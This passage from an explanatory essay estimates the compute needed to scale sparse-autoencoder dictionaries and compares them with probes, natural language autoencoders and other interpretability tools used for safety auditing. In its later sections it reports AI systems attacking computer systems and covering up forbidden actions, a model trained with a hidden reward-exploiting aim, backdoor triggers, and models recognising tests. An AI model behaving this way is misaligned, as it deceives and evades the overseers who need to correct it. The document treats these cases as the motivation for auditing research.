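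The main loss comes from duplication. Features for grammar or common words appear in every kind of text, so several experts each need a copy. In the routed dictionaries, between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-copy, compared with almost none in the ordinary one. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the duplication to experts that specialise too little, and proposes sending each vector to at least two experts and choosing the top k latents across all of them. This takes at least twice as much arithmetic as using one expert. Mudide and colleagues found that the gap between routed and ordinary dictionaries narrowed as both grew, and they hope it will be imperceptible in very large ones.

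### Building many scores from a few

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which reduces the arithmetic by splitting the encoder into many small groups. A group might calculate four "base" scores and four "extension" scores, then combine every base with every extension to get 16 latents from eight scores. A latent's score is √(uv) when its base score u and extension score v are both positive, and zero otherwise.

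One base score in a Gemma 2 dictionary responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Combining it with an extension for regional descriptions produced a latent for directional terms, while combining it with an extension for spiritual concepts produced a latent for consciousness and metaphysics.

Kurochkin and colleagues report that they could remove more than 40% of the encoder's arithmetic while losing less than 1% of explained variance. Their largest dictionary had 65,536 entries, and the models they studied had about 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. Larger groups save more arithmetic. One group size they tried, with 8 base and 16 extension scores, produces 128 latents with less than a fifth of the usual encoder arithmetic.

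The decoder still stores a separate direction for every latent, so the method cannot remove more than half of the parameters. The method also assumes that features come in combinations. If each obscure thing has an unrelated direction, two shared scores may not identify it, and explained variance would hardly show the loss.

### What remains of a billion-entry dictionary

Routing gives the largest saving. The next table applies it to a dictionary of a billion entries, with 64 experts and, as before, a width of 16,384 and a subject model of 320 billion parameters. The ranges again depend on how much arithmetic the code skips and how fast the number of training tokens grows.

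| One layer, a billion entries | Ordinary dictionary | 64 experts |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs to train the dictionary | 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²³ to 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOPs to run the subject model | 3.7 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ | the same |
| Total, compared with a 10²⁶ run | 19% to 470% | 0.7% to 9% |
| Parameters | 33 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Memory with Adam | 524 terabytes | 524 terabytes |
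| Training tokens | 0.57 to 2.4 trillion | the same |
| Storage for activation vectors | 19 to 78 petabytes | the same |

The total falls by a factor of 29 to 53 instead of 64. Running the subject model took a negligible share of the compute before this reduction, but takes 17% to 56% after it. Adding a factorized encoder would therefore save less than it seems to. In the case that needs the least compute, halving the encoder's arithmetic would reduce the total by only 22%.

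If the savings hold at this scale, dictionaries of a billion features for each of 100 layers would take between 0.3 and 7 times the compute of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run, compared with 19 to 470 times for ordinary dictionaries. Extracting the features might therefore take less compute than training the model.

One layer's dictionary would still occupy 6,600 GPUs. Each of the 64 experts would have about 16 million entries, roughly as many as OpenAI's whole GPT-4 dictionary, and would need about 100 GPUs to store them. But the GPUs would finish in 3 days to 6 weeks, instead of 12 weeks to nearly six years. The temporary memory for scoring a batch would also shrink 64-fold, to about 8 terabytes.

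Routing could also make the shortage of examples worse. In 0.57 trillion training tokens, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens appears about 570 times. If the router sends all of those vectors to one expert, no examples are lost. If it spreads them evenly, each expert gets about nine, which is probably too few. A coffee shop might come up in restaurant reviews, news reports and private emails, so the outcome depends on whether the router groups text by subject or by style. Mudide and colleagues did not test concepts nearly this rare.

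### Sharing work between layers

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in October 2024 to avoid listing the same feature once per layer. A crosscoder uses a single set of latents for several layers. To score a latent, it takes the dot product of each layer's activation vector with a separate encoder direction and adds the results. The active latents reconstruct the activations of every layer, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer.

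A crosscoder removes duplicate features across layers but doesn't reduce the computation. With 100 layers, each latent needs 100 encoder and 100 decoder directions, so a crosscoder with a billion latents has as many parameters as 100 dictionaries of a billion latents each. In Anthropic's test on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents, which suggests that the layers share many features. But it took about twice the training compute to reach a given loss. A crosscoder does reduce the work after training, because researchers have one billion latents to describe instead of 100 billion.

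Sharing one dictionary among neighbouring layers saves more. In 2024, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari trained one for each group of adjacent layers in Pythia 160M, a 12-layer model, and reported training up to six times faster with little loss of quality. If a 100-layer model were split into ten groups, and each group's dictionary were the same size as a single-layer one, total compute would fall tenfold. The method relies on features keeping nearly the same direction across a group. If a feature's direction drifted, the dictionary would need several latents for it or would reconstruct it poorly.

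A less drastic option is to train one layer's dictionary in full and copy its weights to initialize the next. Ghilardi and colleagues found that this speeds up convergence and often improves the result, again on a small model. It reduces the number of training tokens without changing the arithmetic per token. If each later layer needed a tenth of the usual text, 100 layers would take about as much compute as 11 trained in full. This assumes that the next layer has mostly the same features. A rare feature that first appears there gains nothing from the copied weights, and might not appear often enough in the shorter run to be learned.

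### Choosing the text, and using gradients

Training on text from one domain can reduce the compute far more, because it makes rare concepts more common. Suppose a subject makes up a thousandth of general text, and a concept found only in that subject appears once in a billion tokens of general text. In text on that subject, it appears once in a million tokens. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary trained on that text should need about a million live latents to find the concept, while one trained on general text would need a billion.

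A dictionary of a million entries at this width needs about 2.4 billion tokens if we keep the GPT-4 run's ratio of text to entries. Without skipping, training it takes 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and running the subject model adds 1.5 × 10²¹, for a total of 0.002% of a 10²⁶-FLOP run. A thousand such dictionaries, one for each subject, would take 2% of the run, while a single dictionary of a billion entries would take 470% under the same assumptions. Dividing the dictionary by subject is expert routing done by hand, and it has the same weakness, because each of the thousand dictionaries would learn its own copies of the features for commas and past tenses.

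The evidence so far partly supports training dictionaries on chosen domains. In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on clinical questions and answers, which explained up to 20% more of the variance in medical text than general dictionaries. Anthropic's experiment with added text about biological weapons also supports this approach. Neither project tried to list everything in its domain. Someone also has to choose the domains, and concepts outside them don't benefit.

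Gradients can also help make better use of a fixed number of latents. Olmo and colleagues (2024) changed the TopK rule so that it accounts for how strongly a change in the activation vector would affect the model's output. The rule can then select a weakly active latent that matters to the prediction over a strongly active one that doesn't. For a given number of active latents, their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better. This should reduce waste like the 593 latents that Braun and colleagues found for a single direction.

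Calculating the gradient takes at most another 2P FLOPs per token, which is small next to the compute an ordinary billion-entry dictionary needs. But relying on the gradient could discard information that the model contains without using it for the next few tokens, such as whether a conversation is likely to be a safety test.

### Reading a vector without a complete dictionary

Researchers who only want to know what a model represents at particular moments can use methods that need much less compute. The table gives the compute needed to read one activation vector after training, for the same hypothetical model.

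| Tool | FLOPs per vector | Compared with running the model on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for one concept | 33 thousand | one part in 20 million |
| Dictionary of 131,072 entries | 4.3 billion | 0.7% |
| Billion entries, 64 experts | 510 billion | 80% |
| Billion entries, ordinary | 33 trillion | 51 times |
| Written description of 500 tokens | 320 trillion | 500 times |

A linear probe is a single direction, trained on labelled examples to detect one named concept. Running the subject model on 10,000 labelled passages of 500 tokens each takes about two GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. A probe takes little compute because it detects only one concept. Running a billion probes would take as much arithmetic as scoring a billion latents, and someone would have to find labelled examples for every concept.

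A probe can also detect information that is present in the activation vector but that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues rank the evidence that different methods provide, and they place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale. To explain what the model does with a feature, researchers have to intervene on it and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

A small targeted dictionary needs only unlabeled text on the right subject. It can therefore reveal unexpected distinctions within that subject, such as between modifying a pathogen and dispersing one, but not concerns outside it.

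Natural language autoencoders do not use a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the subject model. One copy writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. Before that, the researchers train both copies on summaries written by Claude, because in early experiments without this step the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

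The descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance in Claude's activation vectors. The large Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65%, although the models and layers differ too much for a strict comparison. A description can also name something that no dictionary has an entry for, because words can be combined freely.

Training this system takes far less compute than training a billion-entry dictionary. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At 40% of peak speed that is about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly 0.04% of what it took to train Gemma itself. Most of the compute is used later, to write some 500 tokens for every vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. For a model of 320 billion parameters, training the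 least compute-intensive ordinary billion-entry dictionary would take as much compute as writing about 60 billion descriptions. A dictionary of that size would therefore save compute only for someone who wanted to read tens of billions of vectors.

The descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False statements were usually still related to the text, and broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they can't check statements about the model's internal reasoning this way. A sparse autoencoder is much less able to add false details because it only performs simple operations on the vector.

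Other tools are far cheaper than written descriptions. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes at an intermediate layer affect the output and reads out the concepts represented at that layer. The lens uses a single linear map at each layer and needs no dictionary. The readout consists of tokens, so it presumably works best for concepts that can be named in a word or two.

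*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly instead of building a dictionary. Researchers had turned to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

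If he is right, nobody needs to train a dictionary to find a model's basic parts. But a standard model with 100 layers of width 16,384 has only about 6.6 million neurons. That is too few for each of a billion concepts to have its own, so most concepts would still have to be combinations of neurons, and a list of single neurons would not include them.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

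Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders less priority. The team had tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that could use only a few latents from a dictionary did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. Dictionaries trained on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were still useful but unlikely to transform the field.

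The result is strong evidence about a concept that researchers can name and illustrate with examples. It provides little evidence about finding concepts nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do.

The team went further that December. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They want to measure progress by results on testable tasks. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, opened with an influential example, Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. The team still released Gemma Scope 2, its largest collection of dictionaries, the same month.

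Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of the motivation is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

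Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. An investigator who has to explain one incident needs the few hundred features active in that transcript, whether the full dictionary contains a hundred million or a trillion.

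### The case for a complete catalogue

Researchers must already suspect something to build a probe or choose a domain. The best argument for a complete dictionary is that it could include the thing they failed to suspect. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to discover it. The team with only ordinary access to the model failed. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a later comparison of eight techniques found that examining the training data and sparse autoencoder latents worked best, but that keyword searches of the data required knowing what to look for. With a dictionary, an auditor can instead look at which latents are active when the model behaves oddly.

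A follow-up weakens the argument somewhat. The model had learned from invented research papers that the reward systems used to train language models share certain biases, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and its hidden aim was to exploit those biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a dictionary trained only on general text. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward system, and it did not reliably help. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with written descriptions of the activations found the hidden aim between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the descriptions.

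So other methods can also discover the unexpected, and in this test one of them did better than the dictionary. The copies of the model that wrote the descriptions had an advantage because they had inherited what the model learned from the invented papers, while the dictionary had to learn the idea from general text that didn't contain it. A larger dictionary trained on the same text might have failed too.

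The descriptions can be incomplete too. They missed the reward-system idea when the researchers trained the method on a later layer of the same model. They also cover only the vectors that someone chooses to read, so they can't show that a model has no feature of a certain kind. A complete dictionary could in principle support that conclusion, which would help anyone certifying that a model is safe.

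In practice, even a very large dictionary would support it only for features that are active somewhere in the dictionary's training text. One worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a secret trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations. A dictionary might reveal a trigger that written descriptions miss, but only if its training text includes the trigger or something close to it.
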